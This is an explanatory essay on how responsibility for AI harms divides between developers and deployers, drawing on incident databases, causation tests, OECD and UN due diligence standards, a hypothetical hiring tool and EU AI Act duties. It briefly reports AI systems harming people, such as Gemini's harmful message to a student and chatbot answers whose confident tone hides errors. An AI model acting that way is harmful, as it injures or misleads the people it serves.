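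Hoffmann then checked the mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database and linked 89 of them to AI failure. AI failure includes errors in systems that deployers used, such as COMPAS and the Arkansas care algorithm, so the 89 is not a count of harms that bypassed a deployer. For another 48 incidents, there was too little information to tell harm by design from misuse. Many of these probably had no deployer in the usual sense, but some may have. Harm by design also covers online marketplaces that allegedly rigged their search results to favour their own products.

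Allmendinger and colleagues provide more recent figures from a study of corporate risk disclosures. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that matter to investors, and the researchers wanted to know whether these disclosures cover the harms that AI does to other people. They collected 9,001 incidents dated between January 2016 and September 2026 from three public databases. For 1,901 of these, a company involved had made suitable filings both before and after the incident.

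The language model Claude Opus 5.5 coded every incident from the database record and the linked articles, and had to support each label with a quotation. A smaller model coded a tenth of the incidents independently, and a human checked 100. One label recorded where the harm first arose.

| Where the harm first arose | Incidents | Share | Type of risk missing from company filings |
|---|---|---|---|
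| In the system's own output or behaviour | 1,107 | 58% | 44% |
| Where people used or encountered the system | 472 | 25% | 58% |
| In wider systems, such as labour markets or the media | 315 | 17% | 60% |

The table leaves out seven incidents whose type of risk companies had disclosed beforehand but then dropped from their filings. The two models agreed fairly well on this label, scoring 0.73 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. They agreed better on the type of risk, scoring 0.88 to 0.90.

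The 58% can include harms that needed a deployer, because the coding rules put a wrong output that harms the person it concerns in the first row even if a deployer acted on it. The row also contains cases in which a defender of the central claim would see no harm. In one, a researcher ran pictures of professional basketball players through emotion recognition tools from Microsoft and Face++. Both tools rated black players' emotions as more negative than white players'. The coders recorded harm to a group's rights, although nobody had used the ratings to treat any player differently.

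The coders also recorded whether a person had reviewed the system's act before it took effect. This measure is closer to the central claim, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true either, because an automatic cut-off counts as having no human review even though someone at the bank chose the cut-off.

The sample also underrepresents malicious use. Malicious actors and misuse account for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 in the sample, mainly because records of these incidents often don't name a company. The sample also leaves out private companies, and OpenAI alone is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent. The 43% is therefore a better guide to how often AI harms people without a deployer's decision, although some of those cases involve organised scammers who would count as deployers.

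Allmendinger and colleagues found that half of the 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company never disclosed. Company filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms such as disinformation and damage to the media. In one undisclosed case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The researchers suggest that companies tend to disclose a harm in filings once someone can make them pay for it. This is an interpretation, since the researchers could observe disclosures but not costs.

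All these counts depend on journalists. Hoffmann warns that press-based databases contain too many incidents that grab attention or fit current debates, and probably too few integration harms. Allmendinger and colleagues add that large, English-speaking companies are overrepresented. Journalists are more likely to report on a threatening chatbot than a refused loan, and OQ's refusal would probably be unknown if she had not gone to court. The databases may therefore exaggerate the share of harms that need no deployer. But many victims of sexual deepfakes presumably never speak to a reporter either, so the size of the bias, and perhaps its direction, is uncertain.

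### Is releasing a system a decision to rely on it?

A defender of the central claim can reply that Google decided to release Gemini to the public and Anthropic decided to run its agents. On this view, releasing a chatbot or starting an agent is itself a decision to rely on whatever it produces, so these cases did have a deployer.

This reply has some merit, because Google had chosen in advance to show users Gemini's responses, subject to its safety filters, much as a bank with an automatic cut-off chooses in advance what to do with each score. The reply is stronger when one company builds a chatbot and another offers it to the public. An insurer that lets a chatbot answer questions about cover has made a real choice, because it could have limited the chatbot to simple questions.

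Some researchers already use "deployer" this broadly. Hoffmann counts OpenAI as the deployer of ChatGPT. Allmendinger and colleagues count a developer as the deployer when it tests its own system before release, and when it leaks its users' content or trains on that content. These researchers need such rules to link incidents to companies and aren't defending the central claim. Their rules also differ. Google would be Gemini's deployer by Hoffmann's reasoning, but Allmendinger and colleagues didn't code it as the deployer in the student's case.

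An AI system can't produce an output unless somebody runs it. If running the system already counts as relying on it, the claim is true by definition, and no harm from an output could ever be a counterexample. We then learn nothing from it about how a harm came about, except that someone had switched the system on.

It also stops showing who is responsible. The original claim was useful to a developer because the deployer was somebody else.

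| Case | Deployer that relied on an output for a decision | "Deployer" if releasing or running a system is enough |
|---|---|---|
| OQ's loan | The lender | The lender and SCHUFA |
| Gemini's message to the student | None | Google |
| A sexual deepfake made at home | None | The app's operator, and perhaps the user |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | None | Anthropic, and perhaps its testing partner |

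In the deepfake case, the broad version may cover two parties without helping to divide responsibility between them. In the case of the tests, we can't use it to determine how much depends on the partner that built the tests, the company that ran them, or how that company had trained its models.

It is better to keep the ordinary meaning of "rely" and limit the claim to systems that organisations use to make decisions about people. Scantamburlo and colleagues limited their claim in roughly this way from the start. The limited claim is informative because it draws attention to things like Lender A's cut-off, which A could change without changing the model. The broad version would be of little use to SCHUFA, which would also count as a deployer and could no longer defend itself by pointing to the lender's decision.

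## Working out each party's connection to the harm

A deployer may not be the only party responsible for a harm that needed its decision, because most harms have more than one necessary condition. OQ would have got her loan if the lender had decided differently, and probably also if SCHUFA had given her a better score. SCHUFA was right that its partners made the decisions, but it could still be partly responsible for the refusal.

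Suppose a developer sells employers a tool that scores CVs out of 100 and deducts 15 points for any gap in employment longer than a year. One employer automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60. A woman who spent 18 months out of work for cancer treatment scores 52 and is rejected. Without the deduction, she would have scored 67. The employer could have prevented this by lowering its cut-off or reading her application, and the developer could have prevented it by leaving out the deduction.

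Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, ask whether a party was a cause of the harm rather than the cause. They suggest the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. This means that it belonged to a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the harm, and that the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. Here the set includes the gap in the woman's CV, the deduction and the cut-off. Without the deduction she would have passed, and without the cut-off nobody would have rejected her, so both are causes. The gap in her CV is also a cause, although nobody would blame her for it.

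The NESS test also works when a backup cause would have produced the harm anyway, as with the lender's second filter. If this employer had also used a second filter, the deduction would still be a cause of the woman's rejection, because it belonged to the set of conditions that actually produced it.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Porter and colleagues use four senses of the word "responsible", building on distinctions drawn by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

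| Kind | What it means | What has to be true | The developer of the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The party was a cause of the harm | It passes the NESS test | Yes, because of the deduction |
| Role | Tasks or duties come with the party's role | The duties should be clear, suited to the context, achievable and compatible with its other duties | Checking whom the deduction affects was probably part of its job |
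| Moral | The harm is the party's own doing, and it may deserve blame | It was a cause, could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the result; to deserve blame, it must also have fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care | Depends on what it knew, or should have known, about people with gaps in their CVs |
| Legal | A court can punish the party or make it pay | For negligence, it owed the person a duty of care and broke it, which caused a harm the duty was meant to cover | Depends on the country and the facts |

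A party has to be a cause of harm before it can be morally or legally responsible for it in these senses, but being a cause isn't enough, which people often forget. NHS England advises staff who investigate patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause" because people associate it so strongly with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated and that investigators can learn from causes without deciding whom to punish.

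The hiring tool is a cause of the rejection, and it has the task of scoring CVs. Porter and colleagues hold that it can't be morally or legally responsible, because it can't choose to act differently and no legal system treats it as a person. A company that says "the algorithm did it" may be right about the cause, but it hasn't named anyone who could be held responsible for the harm.

The conditions on role responsibility protect people who have little real control. If the employer asks one recruiter to check 400 rejections an hour, she can't fulfil the duty, and it would be unfair to blame her for missing the woman with cancer. In practice, people in her position tend to be held responsible anyway. Porter and colleagues call such a person a "liability sink" if she bears the legal liability for a system's failure because she is the easiest to sue, and a "moral crumple zone" if she takes the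 blame because she was closest to the accident.

Porter and colleagues' real example is the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only party held criminally liable. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent. But federal investigators also found failings in the vehicle's safeguards and the company's safety culture, yet prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving division. Either a more attentive driver or better engineering might have prevented the death.

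Responsibility is easier to work out one event at a time. Porter and colleagues imagine a crewless ship that loses its connection to the operator on shore, switches to autonomous mode and hits a crewed vessel, killing several people. Salt had covered the ship's cameras, so its software could not identify the other vessel in time. "Who is responsible for the collision?" is almost impossible to answer on its own, but it becomes easier once we ask who should have kept the connection working, who should have cleaned the cameras, and who decided that the software was ready for bad weather. For the hiring tool, we can ask separately who was responsible for the deduction, the cut-off and the lack of any human check.

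### Cause, contribute or directly linked

Under the standards on business and human rights, what a company should do about a harm depends on how closely it is connected to that harm. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) cover the duty of states to protect human rights, the responsibility of companies to respect them, and access to remedy. According to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD uses the same test of connection in its AI guidance, published on 19 February 2026.

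The test has three possible findings. A company causes an adverse impact if its own conduct is enough to produce it. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025), by the consulting firm BSR, gives the example of a security company that builds an AI surveillance tool and uses it on political dissidents. Failing to act can also count as conduct, since the commentary reproduced in OECD Watch's *Commentary Ch. IV Paragraph 42* includes omissions among a company's activities.

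A company contributes to an impact if it brings it about together with others, or makes it easier or more attractive for someone else to do so. The OECD adds that the contribution must be substantial, so trivial ones don't count. BSR's example is a data supplier that knowingly gives a developer datasets full of discriminatory content.

A company is directly linked to an impact if a business relationship connects the impact to the company's operations, products or services, but the company neither causes nor contributes to it. BSR puts the developer of a well-protected chatbot in this category when bad actors get around the protections and use the chatbot for disinformation.

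"Cause" is narrower here than in the NESS test. A company that contributes to a harm would usually pass the NESS test, and a company that is only linked to it might too, since the disinformation campaign could not have used that chatbot if nobody had built it. BSR says a company causes an impact when its conduct "alone" is sufficient, but we can't take this too literally, because a deployer nearly always relies on something another company made. In an example below, the OECD treats a customer as causing an impact with a tool it had bought.

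| Finding | Its own conduct | Influence over others | Remedy for the people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | Stop or prevent the impact | Use it where it would help | Yes |
| Contributes | Stop or prevent its contribution | Use it to reduce whatever impact remains | Yes, to the extent of its contribution |
| Directly linked | Nothing of its own to stop, though it may have to suspend or end a relationship | Use it, and build more if it has too little | Not expected to provide any, but should press the company that caused the harm to do so |

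The standards call this influence "leverage". A developer often has a good deal of it, because it can write conditions into its contracts and, after a sale, withhold updates, customer support or the servers a tool runs on. An employer with 200 staff has much less leverage over the company that built its software. The OECD suggests that companies in this position work together, as far as competition law allows.

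Ruggie (2016), who led the work on the UN principles, wrote that ending the relationship must be an option, particularly when abuses are severe and a reasonable time has passed without progress. The OECD treats leaving as a last resort and accepts that it may be impossible with developers of general-purpose AI, because there are so few. A company that stays should keep monitoring the relationship and may want to explain publicly why it hasn't left.

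Whether a company contributes to a harm or is only directly linked to it matters because a company that is only linked is not expected to provide remedy, as Debevoise and Enodo (2017) confirm. This is also the hardest distinction to draw, and BSR acknowledges that it can be blurred. BSR recommends considering three factors from B-Tech, a UN project on technology companies: whether the company made the harm easier, whether it encouraged the harm, and how good its due diligence was. Under the due diligence factor, a company that knew or should have known about a harm and did nothing may count as contributing.

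A party's connection to a harm can change over time. The OECD imagines a company that buys labelled medical images to train a system for detecting skin cancer. The supplier's workers suffer psychologically from looking at graphic images and get no support. At first the buyer is only linked to the harm, but if it keeps buying and does nothing about the problem, it may come to contribute to it.

In another of the OECD's examples, a developer makes a surveillance tool that reads workers' messages and flags fatigue or negative remarks about the company. It sells the tool to a firm with a record of unlawful union busting, which uses the results to dismiss people it suspects of organising a union. The developer contributes to the harm because the intended use was likely to do harm, the design lacked safeguards and the customer's record was a warning. A university then gets the same tool for a productivity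 study and secretly monitors its own staff with it. In this case, the OECD concludes that the developer did not substantially facilitate the harm.

I find the second verdict less convincing than the first. The university gave less cause for suspicion as a customer, but the tool was the same and still lacked safeguards. Under BSR's factors, a design that foreseeably makes misuse easier can count as contributing to harm, whoever the customer is. The OECD's verdict would be easier to accept if the developer had limited the university's version to the volunteers in the study.

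### One hiring tool, three sets of facts

The findings for the hiring tool also depend on facts beyond the score and the rejection. Consider three versions of the story.

In the standard version, the developer leaves the deduction on by default and advertises the tool as a way to reject most applicants unread. It has never checked who has gaps in their CVs. The employer uses the tool as advertised and doesn't check either. The employer causes the impact by rejecting the applicants, and the developer contributes to it by making those rejections easier and encouraging them.

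In the misuse version, the developer has tested the deduction and found that it penalises people who have been ill or cared for children. The developer switches the deduction off, explains why, forbids customers to switch it on, and audits how they use the tool. One employer gets around the lock and hides this from the auditors. The employer still causes the impact, but the developer is now only directly linked to it.

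In the service version, employers send all their applications to the developer, which runs the screening, chooses the cut-off and returns only the CVs that pass. The developer causes the impact. An employer that asked good questions and got false answers is directly linked to the impact, while one that never asked, or that demanded a shortlist of ten regardless of how the developer chose them, probably contributes to it.

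| Version | Employer | Developer | Who owes the applicant a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Causes | Contributes | Both |
| Misuse | Causes | Directly linked | The employer |
| Service | Directly linked or contributes | Causes | The developer, and the employer if it contributed |

The woman's experience is the same in all three versions, so an investigator could not work out each company's connection to the harm from the harm alone. The investigator would need the contract, the default settings, the advertising and the test results, and would need to know when each company learned of the problem. If the developer in the misuse version discovers what the employer is doing and renews the employer's licence anyway, the developer will probably contribute to the next rejection.

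According to the OECD, a remedy should, where possible, put people in the situation they would be in if the adverse impact had not occurred. For this applicant, that probably means a fair reading of her application, not the job itself, since the employer might have chosen someone else anyway. If the employer has already filled the post, an apology, compensation or a place in the next round may be the best available remedy. Under the test, both companies in the standard version should provide a remedy, but the test doesn't determine whether the developer should pay 20% or 60% of the cost.

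### The OECD's guidance and its critics

The test of connection is one part of a longer process, which the OECD sets out in six steps:

1. Build responsible business conduct into policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential adverse impacts.
3. Stop, prevent and reduce them.
4. Track whether this is working.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide a remedy or cooperate in one where appropriate.

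In step 2, companies find out whether they cause, contribute to or are linked to an impact, which determines what they do in steps 3 and 6. They repeat the steps and often carry out several at once. If they can't deal with every impact immediately, they should start with the most significant ones, judged by likelihood and severity. Severity covers how grave the impact is, how many people it reaches and how hard it is to reverse.

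The OECD also assigns companies to three groups:

- Group 1 supplies what AI systems need, including data, code, money, computing power and hardware.
- Group 2 designs, builds, tests, distributes and operates the systems.
- Group 3 uses them in its own operations, products or services.

The developer of the hiring tool is in Group 2 and the employer is in Group 3. If the developer also sells the CV data it has collected, it is in Group 1 as well. A company's group doesn't determine its connection to a harm. Across the three versions of the hiring case, a Group 2 company caused the impact in one, contributed to it in another, and was only linked to it in the third.

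The guidance is voluntary and separate from legal liability, but it has unusually broad support. *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, a post on the OECD's AI policy blog, lists all the OECD's member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU as backers. These governments run National Contact Points, which consider complaints that a company has not followed the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises.

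OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups at the OECD, was disappointed with the guidance after two years of lobbying. It objects that the guidance doesn't list or give detailed examples of the many harms AI can do to people's rights, workers and the environment. Petterson reports a similar complaint from the trade unions' advisory committee, which wanted specific recommendations on labour rights and an acknowledgement of collective bargaining. The OECD deliberately left out a fixed list so that the guidance would not go out of date.

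That is a reasonable aim, but the critics have a point. A company told to look for its own "priority risks" may well miss those its staff never experience. A list of examples could be updated. The OECD planned to add case studies in an online tool later in 2026, which might fill part of this gap.

OECD Watch also criticises the guidance for not addressing governments as users, and possible misusers, of AI. This matters because the deployer was a government body in several of the worst cases in earlier sections (a state agency in Arkansas, the Home Office in Britain and the tax authority in the Netherlands). The guidance is written for companies, so it covers what the suppliers of such systems should do, but it offers much less on the government bodies that cut the care, cancelled the visas or stopped the payments. OECD Watch still recommends that campaigners use it in complaints, because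 it covers remedies and consultation with affected people better than many parallel laws and standards.

### Competing views on dividing responsibility

People who disagree about how to divide responsibility often mean different kinds of responsibility. BSA is mainly interested in role responsibility and wants each company's duties to fit its role. It compares its approach to privacy law, which distinguishes companies that decide how and why to process personal data from companies that process it for them. BSA thinks deployers are generally best placed to judge whether a use fits the tool's purpose, arrange human oversight, review outputs and hear complaints.

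This makes sense for much of the hiring case. The employer knows whether a job really requires recent experience, and the developer usually doesn't. But BSA treats a developer's ignorance of how customers use its tools as inherent in its role, when it is partly a choice. The developer could ask its customers what cut-offs they use, and not knowing something is a weak defence for a company that could easily have found it out. The OECD suggests that developers consider collecting information about their customers and flagging high-risk sales for further checks.

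The participants in Norhashim's Singapore roundtable were more concerned with liability. They compared developers with suppliers of raw materials and makers of components, based on design choices and on whether anyone else could find out about a product's flaws. The 15-point deduction is a design choice that an employer may not be able to see, so the hiring tool is clearly a component. If the employer had asked a general-purpose language model to rank CVs, the model would be closer to a raw material, though its training could still have given it a bias against gaps in employment. Deployers who retrain a model on their own data also make some of the design choices.

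Making a model open-source may affect its developer's legal and ethical responsibility differently. The roundtable participants thought that a developer's liability might be lower when anyone can inspect its model, and noted that open-source licences commonly limit liability. In *When AI Moves Downstream*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argue that open-source developers have more ethical responsibility because they have less control over who uses their work. Both views could be right. Publishing a model lets careful employers find its flaws, which is a reason to expect more of them, but it also lets careless employers use it, which is a reason for the developer to take more care before publishing.

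Grodzinsky and colleagues consider how risky the software is, how sensitive its data are, how much the developer knows about future users and whether the software has a special purpose. A compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a computer, has so many uses that its author has little responsibility for any particular program built with it. The developer of a tool for matching DNA samples has more responsibility for how it is used. The hiring tool is closer to the DNA tool because it too has one purpose and handles sensitive information about people.

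*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) addresses the responsibility gap, in which it is unclear whether anyone had enough control or knowledge to be blameworthy for a harm. The gap can arise with autonomous systems because large teams build them, nobody can fully predict what they will do, and the people who build them are far removed from the eventual harm. Goetze argues that developers should take responsibility for the harm even if they aren't at fault.

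We already expect this of people in other situations. If a child pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner, the parents should apologise, check that the cousin is all right and help clean up. They didn't pour the gravy, but it would be odd if they only told the child off, as a stranger might. Goetze also uses Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who hits a child who runs into the road. The driver did nothing wrong, but we'd expect him to feel differently about it than a bystander would, and to want to make up for it.

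Goetze calls this connection "moral entanglement". It arises when we can't say exactly where one party's agency ends and another's behaviour begins. Developers choose a system's training data and goal and decide when it is good enough to release, so what it later does partly expresses their choices. Goetze's earlier paper, *Moral entanglement* (2021), distinguishes between accepting fault, taking on obligations and fulfilling them. A developer can take on obligations and fulfil them without accepting fault, by explaining what happened, apologising and helping to put it right.

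Goetze's view is useful for surprising failures, but a developer could use it as an excuse. Grodzinsky and colleagues reply that developers have a duty to anticipate problems, and that those who do this carelessly are more directly accountable than parents are for a child's behaviour. That seems right for the hiring tool. Someone decided to deduct 15 points, and a few minutes' thought about why people stop working would have revealed the problem. If a model had learned an obscure penalty that careful tests didn't detect, the comparison with parents would fit better. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) goes further and denies that autonomous AI creates a responsibility gap.

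Other critics are more worried about companies pushing blame onto users. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, criticize the line under ChatGPT's answers that tells people to check important information. They argue that it leaves users to deal with errors that the system's confident tone makes harder to notice. They see the same pattern in companion apps that remind teenagers they are talking to a machine but let them keep using the app. They add that public debate has limited room, so blaming individuals tends to crowd out demands for better design or regulation.

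Their article is an opinion piece, and a warning label doesn't prove that a company is avoiding its duties. They accept that some users, such as lawyers who cite cases a chatbot invented, have duties of their own. They are mainly concerned with individual users, who rarely have the staff, contracts or test data that a bank or employer has. Their argument is therefore weaker when a developer passes work to a large deployer, but it applies again if that deployer passes the work to a recruiter who has nine seconds per CV.

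### Who can fix the fault for less?

Comparing costs gives a more precise version of BSA's idea that duties should go to whoever is best placed to act. Suppose 50 employers use the hiring tool. The developer can spend 20,000 to remove the deduction for everyone, or each employer can spend 5,000 to correct the scores itself. One employer has also set its cut-off too high for the jobs it advertises. It can fix this for 2,000, but the developer would need 10,000 because it would first have to study the employer's jobs.

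| Fault | Cost if the developer fixes it | Cost if the employers fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The deduction, at 50 employers | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| The cut-off, at one employer | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Both | 30,000 | 252,000 |

The cheapest arrangement is for the developer to fix the deduction and the employer to fix its cut-off, which costs 22,000 in total. Having the developer do both would cost 8,000 more, and having the employers do both would cost 230,000 more.

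These results depend on the number of employers and the number of bad cut-offs. With four employers, removing the deduction would cost the same whether the developer or the employers did it, and with fewer it would be cheaper for the employers to correct their own scores. If k of the 50 employers had set their cut-offs badly, fixing everything would cost the developer 20,000 + 10,000k and the employers 250,000 + 2,000k. With 29 or more bad cut-offs, giving every job to the employers would be cheaper than giving every job to the developer. Giving each job to the party that can do it for less would still be much cheaper than either.

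A fault that looks local may also have a common source. Suppose all 50 employers chose a cut-off of 60 because the developer's setup guide recommended it. Fixing the cut-offs one by one would cost the employers 100,000. If the developer could correct the guide and notify everyone for 10,000, it would now be the party that could fix the fault more cheaply. An investigator should therefore ask where a deployer got its cut-off before treating it as the deployer's own mistake.

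The party that could fix a fault most cheaply may have no reason to do so. Suppose each employer expects to lose 4,000 from complaints if the deduction stays, and the developer expects to lose nothing. No employer will spend 5,000 to save 4,000, so the deduction stays and the employers lose 200,000 in total, ten times what the developer would have spent to remove it. They could each pay the developer 400 to remove it, but every employer would prefer to let the others pay. Norhashim also reports that deployers with few developers to choose from may have to accept a contract as it is. The developer might still act to keep its customers, but making it bear some of the losses would give it a more reliable reason.

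Knowledge of a fault matters as well as cost, because the party that can fix the fault may not know about it. The employers hear from rejected applicants, and the developer can change the tool. Neither could do the whole job cheaply alone, but a sensible division would have the employers report what they see and the developer act on the reports.

The party that can fix a fault most cheaply also isn't necessarily the one to blame, or the one that should compensate the woman with cancer. If someone working for one of the employers had secretly added the deduction to the shared software, the developer might still be able to remove it most cheaply. Comparing the parties' costs also doesn't show whether the fault should be fixed at all. An economist might leave a fault alone if fixing it cost more than the harm it did. BSR rejects that reasoning for human rights, because benefits to some people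 don't cancel out harm to others. A company with limited money may deal with the most severe impacts first, but it can't ignore the woman's rejection because the tool helped other applicants find work.

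## What developers should do

The developer of the hiring tool could have removed the deduction for career gaps more easily than its 50 customers could have corrected their scores, but only if it had known whom the deduction affected. Much of a developer's work on preventing harm is finding such effects early, telling customers about them and fixing what customers can't. From December 2027, EU law will require a good deal of this for "high-risk" AI systems, which include hiring tools. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the AI Act with this year's amendments marked, sets out the duties article by article.

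### Choosing a target and exchanging information

A developer should start with the target, which is what the model predicts. If the hiring tool's developer trains it to predict which applicants recruiters invited to interview in the past, it will learn the recruiters' mistakes along with their good judgement. Predicting who was still in the job after a year would be easier to defend, though people also leave for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a bad manager or a sick parent. Article 10 of the Act will require developers to examine their assumptions about what their data measure, including any assumption that past interview invitations measure ability.

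Scantamburlo and colleagues have the customer choose the target, so the target comes first in their table of the minimum each role must give the other. The rest of the table depends on whether the customer only wants to maximise its own benefit or also wants to meet a standard of fairness between groups.

| Customer's aim | Customer gives the developer | Developer gives the customer |
|---|---|---|
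| Its own benefit only | Target variable | Prediction model; the model's performance; calibration function |
| Its own benefit, within a fairness constraint | Target variable; sensitive attribute | Prediction model; the model's performance; calibration function for each group; baseline distribution for each group |

The sensitive attribute is the characteristic, such as age, that defines the groups. A calibration function converts a model's raw score into a probability, and a baseline distribution shows how many people in a group have each probability.

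Lender A, which should lend only when the probability of repayment is above 0.80, needs all of these items. Suppose the developer doesn't report the model's performance, and the model gives all 200 applicants from the earlier example a probability of 0.795. The model is perfectly calibrated, because about 159 of the 200 would repay, but it doesn't separate the applicants who would repay from those who wouldn't. A would refuse everyone and earn nothing, whereas it earned 500 with the better model.

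Many models produce raw scores that aren't probabilities, so deployers can also lose money if developers don't provide a calibration function to convert them. If A treats a raw score of 0.85 as an 85% chance of repayment, but only 75% of people with that score repay, A will expect to gain an average of 2.5 on each of their loans and will lose 2.5 instead.

A model can also be calibrated overall but not within each group. Suppose equal numbers of older and younger people have a score of 0.78, and 78% of them repay, but the rate is 74% among the older people and 82% among the younger ones. If A refuses them all, it turns away younger applicants who were good enough by its own standard, and it won't find out unless the developer reports calibration by group.

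Without the score distributions, A couldn't choose fair cut-offs even if every probability were right. It might assume that younger and older applicants' scores are spread the same way and conclude that a cut-off of 0.80 approves 70% of both groups, when it approves only 30% of younger applicants. With the distributions, A can see two ways to approve both groups at equal rates, besides refusing everyone: lowering the cut-off for younger applicants to 0.75, which earns 400, or approving everyone, which loses 50.

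The developer can't produce these group figures until the customer names the sensitive attribute. A developer that has to guess may test by sex but not by age.

Testing by group also requires data that developers may not be allowed to use. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as health and ethnicity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, added Article 4a, which lets developers and deployers use such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. Whoever uses the data must delete it once the bias is corrected and may not share it with anyone else.

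An employer therefore couldn't use this exception to send the developer its applicants' medical histories and ask whether the deduction penalises illness. But each company could run its own test and share the summary figures, which are all the table requires.

Scantamburlo and colleagues worked out this list for some common measures of group fairness and expect other standards to require other information. The developer can also build fairness into the model itself, but then the customer usually has to fix its decision rule in advance and has less freedom to change it later. Lender B treated the two age groups evenly until its threshold rose to 0.64, so a model tuned to B's old threshold could become unfair in the same way.

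### Testing and stating the purpose

A developer that knows its customer's cut-off can test less. If Lender A never lends below 0.80, it doesn't matter to A whether the model gives someone 0.30 or 0.40. A developer with many customers, or with one customer whose interest rates may change, has to get the probabilities right across the whole range.

Article 9 of the Act will require developers to test a high-risk system before they sell it, against measures and thresholds set in advance. This makes it harder to run twenty tests and report only the best result. Article 10 adds that the data should suit the people and setting the system is for. A tool trained only on applications for office jobs in Germany may do badly on applications from nurses in Portugal.

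An average over all applicants would probably have hidden the hiring tool's problem, since few people have long gaps in their CVs. The developer could have found the 15-point difference immediately by scoring the same CV twice, once with an 18-month gap and once without. It would then have needed to find out why people have such gaps.

Article 9 also puts the possible responses in order. A developer should first remove a risk through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for what remains, and also give customers information and, where appropriate, training. A developer that could remove the deduction shouldn't keep it and print a warning in the manual. The same order supports Maitra and colleagues' complaint about the line under ChatGPT's answers, although ChatGPT in ordinary use is not a high-risk system under the Act.

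The instructions for use must state the system's intended purpose and any foreseeable misuse that could endanger people's health, safety or rights. It helps to be specific. An employer who reads "ranks applications for a recruiter who then reads each one; not for automatic rejection" knows that it can't use the tool to reject most applicants unread, whereas "supports recruitment" would cover almost anything. The developer's advertising must be consistent with the instructions.

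A customer would also look in the instructions for the items in Scantamburlo and colleagues' table. Article 13 covers accuracy and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups. It doesn't explicitly mention calibration or score distributions, although a regulator might count them as information that customers need to interpret the output. A developer might comply with the article and still leave Lender A unable to choose fair cut-offs, so a careful customer should ask for these items in its contract.

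### Outputs that people can question

Article 14 will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The Arkansas care algorithm would not have met this requirement if, as the federal official said, nurses could not use their discretion to change the hours.

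The article also covers automation bias, but it only requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. An on-screen warning might satisfy that requirement, but it probably wouldn't reduce the bias much. A developer could instead test its interface as it tests its model. It might give reviewers 50 files with ten planted errors, showing half of them the score first and the other half only after they have written down their own opinion. If the first group accepts eight of the ten errors and the second accepts five, the developer should sell the second version.

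When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Two checks are better than one, but ETS also had two people listen to each voice match and never established how accurate those listeners were.

### After release

The technical documentation for a high-risk system is mainly for the authorities. The developer must write it before selling the system, keep it up to date and hold it for ten years. Scantamburlo and colleagues argue that documentation shouldn't be left to engineers alone, because other people also shape how a system works. For instance, an employer that raises a hiring tool's cut-off from 60 to 70 changes how the tool affects applicants, but the developer's files won't show the change unless the employer reports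 it.

A high-risk system must also log events automatically, and a developer that controls the logs must keep them for at least six months. Six months may be too short for hiring, since a rejected applicant may take longer to learn that software scored her.

Developers are well placed to monitor a system after release because they can combine data from many customers. Suppose each of the 50 employers sees 20 applicants with long career gaps in a year and rejects 60% of them, compared with 50% of similar applicants without gaps. At one employer the difference is two people, which could easily be chance. Across all 50 it is 100 people out of 1,000, which is very unlikely to be chance. No employer could detect this pattern from its own data, but the developer can detect it only if the employers report their decisions.

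Developers need to monitor more than accuracy, because a model can stay accurate while its use makes people worse off, as in van Amsterdam and colleagues' radiotherapy example. The Act requires a monitoring plan for each high-risk system. An earlier version of the law required the European Commission to set a binding template. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

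When a developer learns that a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must immediately investigate the causes, together with the deployer if the deployer reported the problem, and inform the authorities. Developers must also report serious incidents. The Commission consulted on draft guidance on reporting them in September 2025, but had not published a final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* described the 2026 amendments. One rejected applicant is unlikely to look like a serious incident, so a developer could set its own trigger, such as a ten-point gap in rejection rates that lasts three months.

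If a system doesn't comply with the Act, Article 20 requires the developer to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to tell the deployers. If the hiring tool runs on the developer's own servers, the developer could remove the deduction overnight. If employers have installed copies, the developer has to reach each of them and persuade them to update. The correction doesn't help people the tool has already marked down. Article 20 doesn't require the developer to contact these people, and the developer usually couldn't, so it should at least give each employer a list of the affected applications.

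### Which EU rules apply now

None of the Act's high-risk duties bind the hiring tool's developer yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards and many of the national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI; duties on staff's AI literacy, which the 2026 amendments softened |
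| 2 August 2025 | Rules for developers of general-purpose models; rules on penalties |
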